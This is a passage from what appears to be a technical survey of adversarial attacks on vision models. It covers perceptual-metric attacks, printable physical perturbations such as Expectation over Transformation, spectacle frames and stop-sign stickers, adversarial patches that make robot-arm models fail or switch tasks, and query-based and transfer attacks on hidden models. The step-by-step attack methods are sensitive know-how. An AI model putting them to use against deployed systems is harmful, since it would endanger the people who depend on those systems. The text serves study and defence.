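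Carlini and Wagner's search keeps shrinking the perturbation after it fools the model. LPA doesn't penalize the size of a perturbation inside the bound, so it can use the whole allowance to increase the model's error. Laidlaw and colleagues adjust λ during the search and, if the final image is outside the bound, move it back inside.

To check the distance against human judgement, a study showed people recruited online a photograph and an altered copy for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. It collected about 14,000 judgements on seven types of attack, each at three strengths. One type limited the L∞ size of the change and another limited its L2 size. A third altered the image's JPEG encoding, a fourth warped the image slightly, a fifth recoloured it, and the last two were the new perceptual attacks. Some pairs were identical,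 and people called these different only 4.1% of the time.

LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference, higher than L2 or SSIM. This correlation is between averages for each attack at each strength, so LPIPS may be less reliable for a single image.

LPA was the strongest attack for a given level of visibility. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced even the most robust classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues tested to 2.4% accuracy. They had trained this classifier on examples from a faster version of LPA. The table compares this classifier with others trained in different ways. "All five" is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every attack except the two perceptual ones.

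| Trained against | No attack | L∞ attack | Warping | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ attack | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 attack | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual attack | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Training against L∞ changes gives the best result under an L∞ attack, but an attacker who can choose among the five methods can fool the resulting classifier with almost any image. Perceptual training raises accuracy against all five from 12.3% to 32.5%, although it uses none of them. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that a warp and a recolouring that people find equally noticeable can have vastly different pixel distances. A pixel limit wide enough to include both would allow far too much, while LPIPS gives them similar distances. Perceptual training does lower accuracy on unaltered images.

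### Attacking the distance itself

LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can compute its gradients as easily as a classifier's. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of images, each with an original and two distorted versions, where everyone asked had agreed which version was closer to the original. They then altered the closer version until the metric ranked it as further from the original. When using projected gradient descent, they changed each pixel value by at most about 4 levels out of 255. Their results include only cases where the metric had agreed with people before the attack.

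| Metric | Rankings reversed by projected gradient descent | Rankings reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG, a larger classifier | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS, another learned metric | 21% | 67% |

Ghildyal and Liu consider both kinds of change imperceptible, though Akan and colleagues would probably disagree about the single-pixel change. LPIPS matches human judgments of ordinary distortions more often than L2 does, but it was much easier to fool.

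These attacks cause a metric to assign a large distance to a change that people can barely see. Someone minimising a visual penalty would benefit from the opposite error, where a visible change gets a small distance. The same gradients can be used to search for such errors, and an optimiser may find one even if nobody intended it to.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, saw something similar with SSIM. When they used it as the penalty in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the attack always succeeded but left visible noise along the four edges of the image, possibly because pixels near an edge fall within fewer of SSIM's windows and so count for less. They report no such noise with LPIPS as the penalty. The perturbations with LPIPS were much larger in pixel terms and sometimes resembled a change in lighting, which a viewer without the original might accept as natural.

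*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes several attempts to make the metrics themselves harder to attack. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS trained on adversarial examples. LipSim uses a network whose output can't change by more than its input does, which makes it possible to prove that small perturbations have only a limited effect. The paper's own approach starts from attack-resistant versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

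An easier precaution is to check the result with a metric the attacker did not optimise. Ghildyal and Liu tested 18 other metrics on images made to fool LPIPS with AlexNet. Their strongest combination of attacks reversed between 10% and 43% of those metrics' correct rankings, so a second metric would catch many of the errors but not all.

### Recent tests of what people notice

Asking people is the most direct check, and Sharif and colleagues recommended it alongside any computed distance. The largest recent effort is *SCOOTER* (2025), a benchmark with more than 30,000 human ratings. It covers "unrestricted" attacks, which have no limit on pixel distance and can, for example, recolour an image. People could easily tell the altered images from real ones, although earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible. Attacks that fooled models more often were not reliably less visible.

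People have noticed the changes made by other attacks less often. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed people 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order. Participants identified 42% of the altered images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. These rates mean little without the share of clean images that participants wrongly marked as altered, since someone guessing at random would identify half of the altered images.

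The same paper compared four attacks, all with ε = 16. Each participant saw ten images from each attack and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because all 40 images were altered and participants had to pick half, the percentages only rank the attacks. Still, they show how much visibility can vary under the same pixel limit.

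When an attack is confined to a patch of the image, the patch's location also affects how visible it is. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that chooses both the location and the contents of the patch to make it hard to see. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning correctly picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a standard patch attack. The sample was small, but the participants knew what to look for and had the clean image beside the altered one.

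### Subtle changes can influence people too

A person may not notice a perturbation and still be slightly influenced by it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested this with pairs of almost identical pictures. For example, both might show the same omelette, with one altered to make neural networks answer "cat" and the other to make them answer something else. Participants had unlimited time to choose the more cat-like picture.

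With changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, people chose the picture favoured by the networks 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was small but statistically reliable across 389 people, and it grew with larger changes. In the same test, a neural network not used to compute the perturbations chose the favoured picture 85.3% of the time.

Veerabadran and colleagues found that people's preference between the same two pictures changed with the question, so people weren't simply choosing the sharper or less distorted one. When asked directly what a single altered picture showed, people made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels. The perturbation therefore influenced a forced choice between pictures but rarely changed what people recognized in them.

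Earlier evidence was mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often work out which label a machine had given to an altered or synthetic image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that this agreement was weak, came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and fell to nearly chance when the experimenters controlled for which images and answer options were used. Many of those images were obviously altered, whereas Veerabadran's group used perturbations of the size that attackers use. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) summarises the wider research as finding that people and models respond to altered images in systematically different ways, whether or not viewing time is limited.

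Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use such small nudges on very large numbers of people, for example to make a politician look more trustworthy. Their experiments used categories such as cats and bottles, and they leave open whether the effect extends to judgements such as trustworthiness.

### Does an attacker need to hide the change?

Measuring visibility assumes that the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018).

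"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" gives many examples of attackers who don't need to make their changes hard to see. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want the stream to stay up and will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. A thief using a fake face to unlock a stolen phone may have nobody watching. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. This works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

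A defence against small changes may do nothing against attackers who make larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a single straight line across the image at a random angle also often caused an error. Finding a line that worked took a median of six attempts and required no access to the weights.

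Goodfellow, a co-author, had intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score. He hoped that solutions would carry over to realistic attacks, but by 2018 they had not. The paper accepts that small perturbations may still be worth studying for what they reveal about neural networks.

The main reply is that a person often reviews the input. Sharif and colleagues give the example of someone in an obvious disguise at an airport, whom security staff can stop. Gilmer and colleagues agree that a less visible change can help an attacker avoid detection for longer or deny having done anything. But they argue that such an attacker needs an input that looks ordinary, which is a weaker requirement than matching a particular original. A guard who has never seen the attacker's bare face can't tell how much the disguise changes it. LPIPS and the pixel distances compare an image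 with its original, so limits on them may rule out changes that wouldn't arouse suspicion.

A human reviewer can also defeat an attack without noticing any tampering. If a driver subtly alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, anyone who checks the photograph will still read the correct number. Similarly, a bank teller who looks at an altered cheque will see the true amount, however well the attacker has hidden the perturbation.

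Hiding the change helps an attacker most when reviewers would recognise tampering but can't classify the input themselves. Gilmer and colleagues describe a building where cameras screen for banned visitors, while guards check only that faces are uncovered and that nobody is acting suspiciously. The guards don't know what the banned visitors look like, so a disguise that fools the cameras and looks like an ordinary face would get past both.

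## Perturbations that survive printing, cameras and movement

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can set every value of the classifier's input. An attacker who works on a physical object controls only that object. A banned visitor, for example, can change what they wear but can't edit the camera's picture. The printer, lighting, camera and viewing angle alter the perturbation before it reaches the classifier.

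### Why printing undoes a perturbation

Printing, cameras and movement often alter an image more than the perturbation does. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) first attacked face-recognition networks using digital photographs. When they could alter the whole face, the attack succeeded every time, with an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel. Printing a perturbation and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, about 13 times the change that had fooled the network.

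Distance and angle also weaken the perturbation. From far away, each camera pixel averages over a larger area of the printed surface, so fine detail cancels out. If the camera tilts, the pattern lands on different pixels, and a change that raised the target's score in one place may lower it in another.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes two more obstacles to attacking a road sign. Digital attacks usually alter the background as well as the object, but an attacker can't control the background behind a real sign, and that background changes as the car moves. The perturbation must also be large enough for a camera to register, which limits how subtle it can be.

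Kurakin and colleagues had already shown that some adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. But *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) points out that they tested only nearly head-on views. Kurakin's team also printed markers around each image, which let software warp the photograph back into a square of the original size.

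### Expectation over Transformation

Athalye and colleagues' own method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), includes the expected disturbances in the search. The attacker looks for one altered object x′ that works on average over many simulated views:

maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

- T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and t is one random draw from it, such as a rotation of 10 degrees with slightly dimmer light.
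- t(x′) is the picture the classifier receives when it views the altered object under those conditions, and t(x) is the same view of the original.
- log P(y* | t(x′)) is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class y*. It rises towards zero as the attack improves.
- The last term is the LAB colour distance between the two views, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A large λ favours a less visible change, the opposite of a large c in Carlini and Wagner's attack.
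- E is the average over all draws of t.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the attacker estimates it afresh at each step:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the altered object and to the original.
3. Run the altered views through the classifier and compute the objective for each.
4. Run the backward pass through the classifier and then through the transformation, to get the gradient with respect to x′.
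5. Average the gradients, take a step, and clip the result to valid colours.

For a solid object, x is its texture, the coloured pattern on its surface, and t includes rendering the object from a particular viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, every pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so t(x′) = Mx′ + b. The gradient for the texture is then Mᵀ times the gradient for the image. Athalye and colleagues modified a standard 3D renderer to supply the coordinates needed for M. Parts of the surface that face away from the camera get no gradient from that view, so a single view can't determine the whole texture. Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step and, because new views were slow to compute, reused up to 32 from the previous step.

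Measuring the colour difference after the transformation also makes sense for a solid object, because a change to the texture matters only as far as a viewer can see it, and areas that fill more of the view matter more.

### Results in simulation and in print

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier whose weights they had, and chose every target class at random. For flat images, the transformations included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifting, noise and small changes in brightness. For 3D objects, they allowed any rotation and varied the camera distance, position and background. They made 200 adversarial objects from ten 3D models, using 20 target classes for each.

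| Test | Views of each | Classified as the target | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 3D objects, simulated | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

Attack success rates varied much more across the simulated objects than across flat images, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points compared with 4.4, and a few objects had rates far below the average. The classifier recognised unaltered objects in only about 69% of the simulated views, but it almost never labelled them as the target class. It recognised the unaltered printed turtle and baseball in every photograph.

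When the classifier did not give a printed object the target label, it often gave a label related to the target. It sometimes labelled the turtle "revolver" or "holster" and the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

The printed results come from only two objects, which Athalye and colleagues photographed while walking around them, so the views are less systematic than the simulated ones. The results are still good evidence that a simple simulation can be enough. The 3D printer reproduced colours poorly and differently each time, so the simulation multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifted it at random. Athalye and colleagues expect that a better printer, or a more detailed model of its errors, would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

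### Choosing the penalty weight and the range of views

Athalye and colleagues used a single fixed λ for the flat images. For each 3D object and target, they tried four values and tested the results on 100 new random views. They report keeping the smallest λ for which more than 90% of these views gave the target class. "Smallest" is probably a slip for "largest", as in Szegedy and colleagues' paper, because the largest λ that passes normally gives the least visible perturbation. The final average of 83.4% suggests that some objects did not reach 90% with any of the four values.

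Testing on new views matters because the search could otherwise find a texture that suits only the views it has already used.

A wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, because each view adds a condition that the same perturbation must meet. Suppose the attacker can change two values, δ = (δ_1, δ_2), and the attack works from a view if that view's linear score reaches 1. From the front, the score is δ_1, so (1, 0) is enough. From the side, it is −0.6δ_1 + 0.8δ_2, so (−0.6, 0.8) is enough. Both perturbations have length 1, but each fails from the other view. The shortest perturbation that works from both is (1, 2), with length 2.24. If the score from the side were −δ_1, no perturbation could work from both.

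The experiments fit this pattern. The average LAB difference per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the 3D objects than for the flat images, though the images and penalty weights also differed. Athalye and colleagues note that the attack is impossible if the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value. An attacker who simulates too narrow a range of transformations has no assurance that the object will fool the model outside that range.

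### Smooth, printable spectacle frames

Sharif and colleagues had taken a related approach two years earlier. They printed patterned spectacle frames that covered about 6.5% of the face image. To make a pattern work on more than one photograph, they optimised it over a set of images of the wearer, and moved the frames by up to three pixels and four degrees at each step. Their objective was

minimise Σ_x loss(x + r, target) + κ_1 · TV(r) + κ_2 · NPS(r)

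where r is the pattern on the frames and the sum runs over the photographs x. The constants κ_1 and κ_2 weight two extra penalties.

TV is total variation, which measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ_{i,j} √[ (r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})² ]

A single flat colour has a total variation (TV) of zero, while a checkerboard alternating between 0 and 1 scores √2 at every pixel away from the edges. Penalising TV gives smooth patches of colour, which cameras capture more reliably and which look more like an ordinary design. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) cites seven later studies that adopted this penalty.

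NPS is the non-printability score. For one pixel colour p̂, it is the product of the distances from p̂ to every colour in a set P that the printer can produce:

NPS(p̂) = Π_{p∈P} |p̂ − p|

If p̂ matches any printable colour, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. To find P, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 resulting colours to 30. They also corrected for the printer's errors by sending it the colour that would print closest to the one they wanted. Athalye and colleagues note that this correction works only if the printer makes the same errors each time, which theirs did not.

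Three of the researchers wore the frames to test two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In each of the six tests where a researcher tried to avoid recognition, the network misidentified them in at least 80% of images. One wearer needed larger frames to fool the smaller network, perhaps because he was the only one of the three who wore glasses in its training photographs.

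Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Of six attempts, two worked on every image, two on about 88% and two on about 16%. When the researchers required the network to be confident before accepting a match, the two attempts at 88% fell to 48% and 75%, and the two at 16% fell to zero. The conditions also favoured the attack, since the wearers kept a neutral expression at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows.

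### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues restricted the perturbation to chosen parts of a sign. Their objective was

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_i [ J(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*) ]

where J is the loss for the target class and f is the classifier. M is a mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else. T_i rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign's position in image x_i.

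They chose the mask in two stages. The first search could change the whole sign but penalised the total size of the changes (the L1 norm), which tends to concentrate the perturbation in a few places. They then placed sticker-shaped masks in those places, where the classifier was most sensitive, and searched again with a Euclidean penalty. The stickers were easy to see, but they were meant to look like graffiti and so were unlikely to arouse suspicion.

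The images x_i included real photographs of signs from different distances and angles, and synthetic variations. Eykholt and colleagues argue that synthetic transformations alone, like those in EOT, can miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues reply that taking and preparing so many photographs for each attack takes a lot of work, and that the method doesn't extend easily to solid objects. Both approaches worked in the researchers' own tests, so the choice probably depends on how well the attacker can simulate the scene.

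The attack aimed to make the classifier label the sign as a speed-limit sign. The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet. For the moving tests, the researchers drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth video frame.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier's training signs | Stationary | From a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
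| Printed poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers imitating written graffiti | American | 66.7% | No result given |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German, with American stop signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed only at close range, in four of the five views from 5 feet and one from 10 feet.

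These rates also depend on the researchers cropping each image to the sign by hand. With a partly random crop, the abstract stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second, though they still caused some error in at least 90% of cases. A car has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it, so these results don't show how commercial cars would respond.

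### Patches that disrupt robots

An adversarial patch is a printed picture that an attacker places in a scene without altering any existing object. The picture can show anything, and the same patch can work in many scenes. Much of the 2026 work on patches concerns robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers mostly test these attacks in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves objects and opens drawers.

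*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that is white-box in the sense used here, because it uses the model's internal attention values and gradients. The paper itself calls the attacker's access grey-box. The main restriction is that the attacker sees only the first few frames of a task. The attack places the patch where the model's attention is highest, then optimises it to draw that attention away from the objects in the instruction and make the arm's path curve more sharply.

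Given 30 frames, the attack made OpenVLA, an open model, fail 81.0% of simulated tasks. JPEG compression and blurring reduced the failure rate only slightly, to 79.2% and 80.2%. Kurakin and colleagues had found that the same operations often undid small perturbations, but a patch can make much larger changes.

Wang and colleagues then printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it facing the camera above a real robot arm. They ran 50 trials of each task with and without it. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. They limited only the patch's size and pixel values, and did not try to make it look natural.

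The real-robot test compared the patch only with no patch, so some of the failures might have occurred with any unfamiliar picture in view. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, included a random patch as a control in simulation. They computed their adversarial patch with white-box access to one model, FastWAM, and used it unchanged on four others. When optimising the patch, they applied EOT to rotation, brightness and contrast, and also modelled perspective and objects that partly hide the patch. The table gives the share of tasks that each robot completed, using whichever of their two versions of the patch worked better on FastWAM.

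| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The random patch accounts for about half of the drop on FastWAM, but most of the drop on the other models comes from the optimisation. The patch's position under an object that the robot had to handle also mattered. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch elsewhere on the table, FastWAM completed at least 73% of its tasks. They also printed the patches and report that these disrupted a real robot, but the main text gives no success rates. They put no limit on how conspicuous the patch could be.

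Making a robot carry out a different task is harder than making it fail. Each altered movement changes the next camera image, so a patch optimised on recorded images may stop working once the robot leaves the recorded path. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that assumes full white-box access and repeatedly runs the robot with the current patch. At the positions the robot reaches, the attack records the movements the model produces when given the attacker's instruction, then adjusts the patch to produce those movements under the user's instruction. Each round concentrates on the point where the robot stops making progress, while preserving the earlier movements needed to get there. In simulation, this made existing attacks redirect the robot more often, and Ye and colleagues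 report that it also worked on a real robot.

A patch may not have to work for long to make a robot fail. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a digital patch from a simulated robot's view after about two seconds of measurable effect. The robot then completed only 36.2% of its tasks, compared with 89.9% after random errors of the same size in its movements. If printed patches have the same effect, one that fools the robot only from certain angles could still make it fail a task.

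In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to make the patch itself look ordinary. They start with a normal picture, add noise, and use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise in small steps. After each step they nudge the picture towards causing the robot movement they want. The generator keeps the picture looking plausible, and the resulting patches scored closer to the unaltered scene than earlier patches on six computed measures of image quality.

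With white-box access, this attack made OpenVLA fail every simulated task. The model failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with the ordinary starting picture. The printed patch also made a real robot arm freeze while it was putting bread in a basket, and the arm resumed when the researchers removed the patch. They gave no success rate for this demonstration. Han and colleagues also built a version that needs no gradients, only the robot's chosen movements. It made the model fail 86.0% of simulated tasks, but by default it used 204,800 queries to make one patch.

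## Attacks on models whose gradients are hidden

Han and colleagues' gradient-free patch took 204,800 queries, which is cheap compared with the most obvious method. An attacker who can't see inside a model can still measure its gradient one input value at a time, by raising the value slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the two answers:

slope for value i ≈ [F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

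Here F is the score the attacker wants to raise, h is a small step, and e_i changes value i alone. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so at two queries per value, one gradient takes 536,406 queries, and a ten-step attack would take over five million. Someone with the weights gets the same gradient from a single backward pass.

Attackers reduce the number of queries they need in two main ways. They can learn more from each query, or they can compute exact gradients on a different model and hope that the perturbation also fools the target.

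### Estimating the gradient from scores

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, change every input value at once, in a random direction. They draw m random directions u_1, …, u_m and estimate the gradient as

ĝ = (1/m) Σ_i { [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] / 2σ } u_i

where σ is a small step size. The part in curly brackets is the slope of the score along direction u_i. Each direction therefore counts in proportion to how much it raises the score, and the estimate takes 2m queries however many pixels the image has.

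Suppose an image has only two values and the true gradient is (3, −1). The score rises at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2 along the direction (1, 1) and at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4 along (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its rate gives (2, 2) and (4, −4), which average to the true gradient, (3, −1).

With a real image, the attacker tries far fewer directions than there are input values, so the estimate of the gradient is crude. For 50 directions and 268,203 values, a step along the estimate typically raises the score by about 1.4% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. The attack can still work, probably because the usual limits on perturbation size are loose. A limit of 0.05 per value allows a perturbation of Euclidean length up to 26 at this image size, while Carlini and Wagner needed an average length of 0.32 to cause an error.

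Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in projected gradient descent, with that limit of 0.05 (about 13 levels out of 255). They attacked 1,000 images, with a random target class for each. On a classifier of small photographs, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and took 4,910 queries on average. On an ImageNet classifier, it succeeded 99.2% of the time and took 24,780 queries on average, less than 5% of the number needed to measure one gradient value by value. Most images needed fewer queries than the average, which a few difficult images raised.

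An attack needs far more queries if the perturbation has to keep working when the view changes. The same group combined their estimates with Expectation over Transformation to make ten images that kept their target label when rotated by up to 30 degrees. These worked on 95.7% of random rotations, but each took an average of 3.78 million queries.

Random search attacks a model without estimating its gradient. The Square Attack, for example, picks a random square in the image, changes its pixels by the maximum allowed, and keeps the change if the score improves for the attacker. In a test by Suya and colleagues, it succeeded on every image after an average of 2,317 queries. Large changes also help when a service rounds its scores, because rounding could hide the tiny differences that a gradient estimate relies on.

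### When the service returns only a few scores, or only a label

Commercial services often return scores for only the few most likely classes. If an attacker wants a stop sign to be classified as "speed limit" and "speed limit" isn't on the list, there is no score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues solve this by starting from a photograph of the target class, so that the class is already on the list. They then alternate between moving the photograph as close to the original image (here, the stop sign) as they can without the target class dropping off the list, and raising the target's score again. With access to only the top 10 of 1,000 scores, this attack succeeded 95.5% of the time and took an average of 104,342 queries, about four times as many as with all the scores.

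They also tried their methods on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels, with scores that seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. In one demonstration, they made the service stop returning gun-related labels for a photograph of a rifle, and in another they made it label a photograph of skiers as "dog". These are single examples, so they don't give a success rate.

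If the service returns only a label, most small changes reveal nothing. The attacker can instead work along the boundary where the label changes:

1. Start from an image that already has the target label, such as a photograph of a speed-limit sign.
2. Blend it with the stop-sign photograph and search for the mixture where the label changes. Halving the interval ten times locates this point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images.
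3. Add small random changes at this point and note which ones keep the target label. Averaging them, and subtracting the average of those that lose it, gives a rough direction away from the boundary.
4. Take a step in that direction, then blend towards the stop sign again.

The image keeps the target label throughout and gradually looks more like the stop sign. The attack fails if the queries run out before the image is close enough. Other versions replace step 3 with a random walk along the boundary. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time with a limit of 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost always.

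### Rate limits and repeated queries

A success rate after 100,000 queries means little if the service doesn't allow that many. At one query per second, the average attack on the ImageNet classifier would take about seven hours, the top-10 version 29 hours, and a rotation-proof image 44 days. If the service allowed 1,000 queries a day, the same attacks would take 25 days, over three months and more than ten years. The provider may also charge for each query.

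The queries look suspicious because ordinary customers rarely send thousands of nearly identical images. A service could store a short code for each image, such as a perceptual hash, and flag accounts whose images keep matching. An attacker could respond by using many accounts, or by shifting and recolouring each image to avoid a match, but altering the images would add noise to the answers and so require more queries.

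Defenders can't limit or watch queries when the attacker has the model on their own hardware. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's machine, which keeps the weights hidden. At the other extreme, someone sending malware to a stranger may get no answers from the stranger's scanner.

### Computing the attack on a substitute

A transfer attack can work without any answers from the target. It has three steps:

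1. Find or train a substitute model that does a similar task.
2. Run a white-box attack on the substitute.
3. Send the resulting image to the target.

The gradients in step 2 are exact, but they belong to the substitute, so an attack can succeed completely on that model and still fail on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured how well more than a hundred published attacks carry over from one model to another. In the untargeted tests below, they computed perturbations for 1,000 images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a budget of 16 levels out of 255. They then tested the altered images on other models, including VGG-16, also convolutional, and ViT, a vision transformer that divides an image into square patches and compares them.

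| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | Errors by ResNet-50 | Errors by VGG-16 | Errors by ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Momentum, with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| Momentum, with shuffled and rotated blocks | 99.0% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Disrupting internal features | 98.4% | 94.1% | 52.7% |
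| Searching for a flat maximum | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| Many transformations and random perturbations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Ten plain gradient steps fooled the substitute on almost every image but fooled ViT on only 7.5%, and ViT may have misclassified some of those anyway. A single large step fooled the substitute much less often but fooled both targets more often. Kurakin and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when images were blurred or compressed.

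### Why perturbations transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial examples suggests one reason that attacks built on a substitute model can work on the target. If models behave almost linearly, the best perturbation follows the signs of the weights, and models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. Even weak agreement between the two models' weights would let an attack have some effect. In the earlier linear classifier, with 10,000 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every input by 0.01 could raise the score by 1.0. If the signs of the substitute's weights match the target's for only 60% of inputs, 6,000 changes raise the target's score and 4,000 lower it, for a net rise of 0.2. This is a fifth of the white-box effect, but about 20 times the typical effect of random noise. To achieve the full effect, the attacker would have to change each input by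 0.05.

Another common explanation is that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that people don't use or notice. Networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that imitates another class's patterns may mislead them all. Suya and colleagues mention a related belief, that adversarial examples lie in a small part of the space of possible inputs. If so, a substitute would need to resemble the target only in that part, which is easier than matching it everywhere.

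These explanations are compatible, and they also suggest that transfer fails because a perturbation can exploit quirks of the substitute that no other model shares. Wang and colleagues describe the plain iterative attack as overfitting to its substitute, much as a classifier can memorise its training examples. The large fall between VGG-16 and ViT fits this explanation, since a transformer processes images very differently from a convolutional network.

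### What raises the success rate

Most improvements try to keep the part of the perturbation that other models would respond to and remove the rest. Momentum does this by carrying earlier gradients forward:

g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + ∇L / ‖∇L‖_1

The attacker then steps in the direction of the signs of g_{t+1}. The factor μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep, and dividing by the total size of the current gradient stops a single large gradient from dominating. Directions that recur build up, while those that appear at only one point tend to cancel.

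Resizing, shifting or rearranging the image before each gradient calculation works in a similar way. This resembles Expectation over Transformation, but the purpose here is to imitate how other models might process the image. Wang and colleagues found that changing separate parts of the image helped more than changing the whole image, and that combining transformations worked well.

A flat maximum is a perturbation where the loss is high and stays high nearby. The target's peaks are unlikely to be in exactly the same places as the substitute's, so a perturbation on a broad peak is more likely to work on both.

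Some attacks aim at a model's internal features rather than its final label. An untargeted version weakens the features that most support the correct class, in the hope that other models also depend on them. A targeted version makes the image's internal features match those of an image from the target class.

Several substitutes are usually better than one. When the benchmark used ResNet-50, VGG-16 and two other convolutional networks together, the error rate on ViT rose from 14.5% to 32.2%. The gain might have been larger if the substitutes hadn't all been convolutional.

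Targeted attacks transfer less well because the target model has to make one particular mistake. One targeted method in the same benchmark succeeded on every image for ResNet-50, but on only 6.2% for VGG-16 and 0.9% for ViT. The best method reached 80.5% for VGG-16 and 41.5% for ViT.

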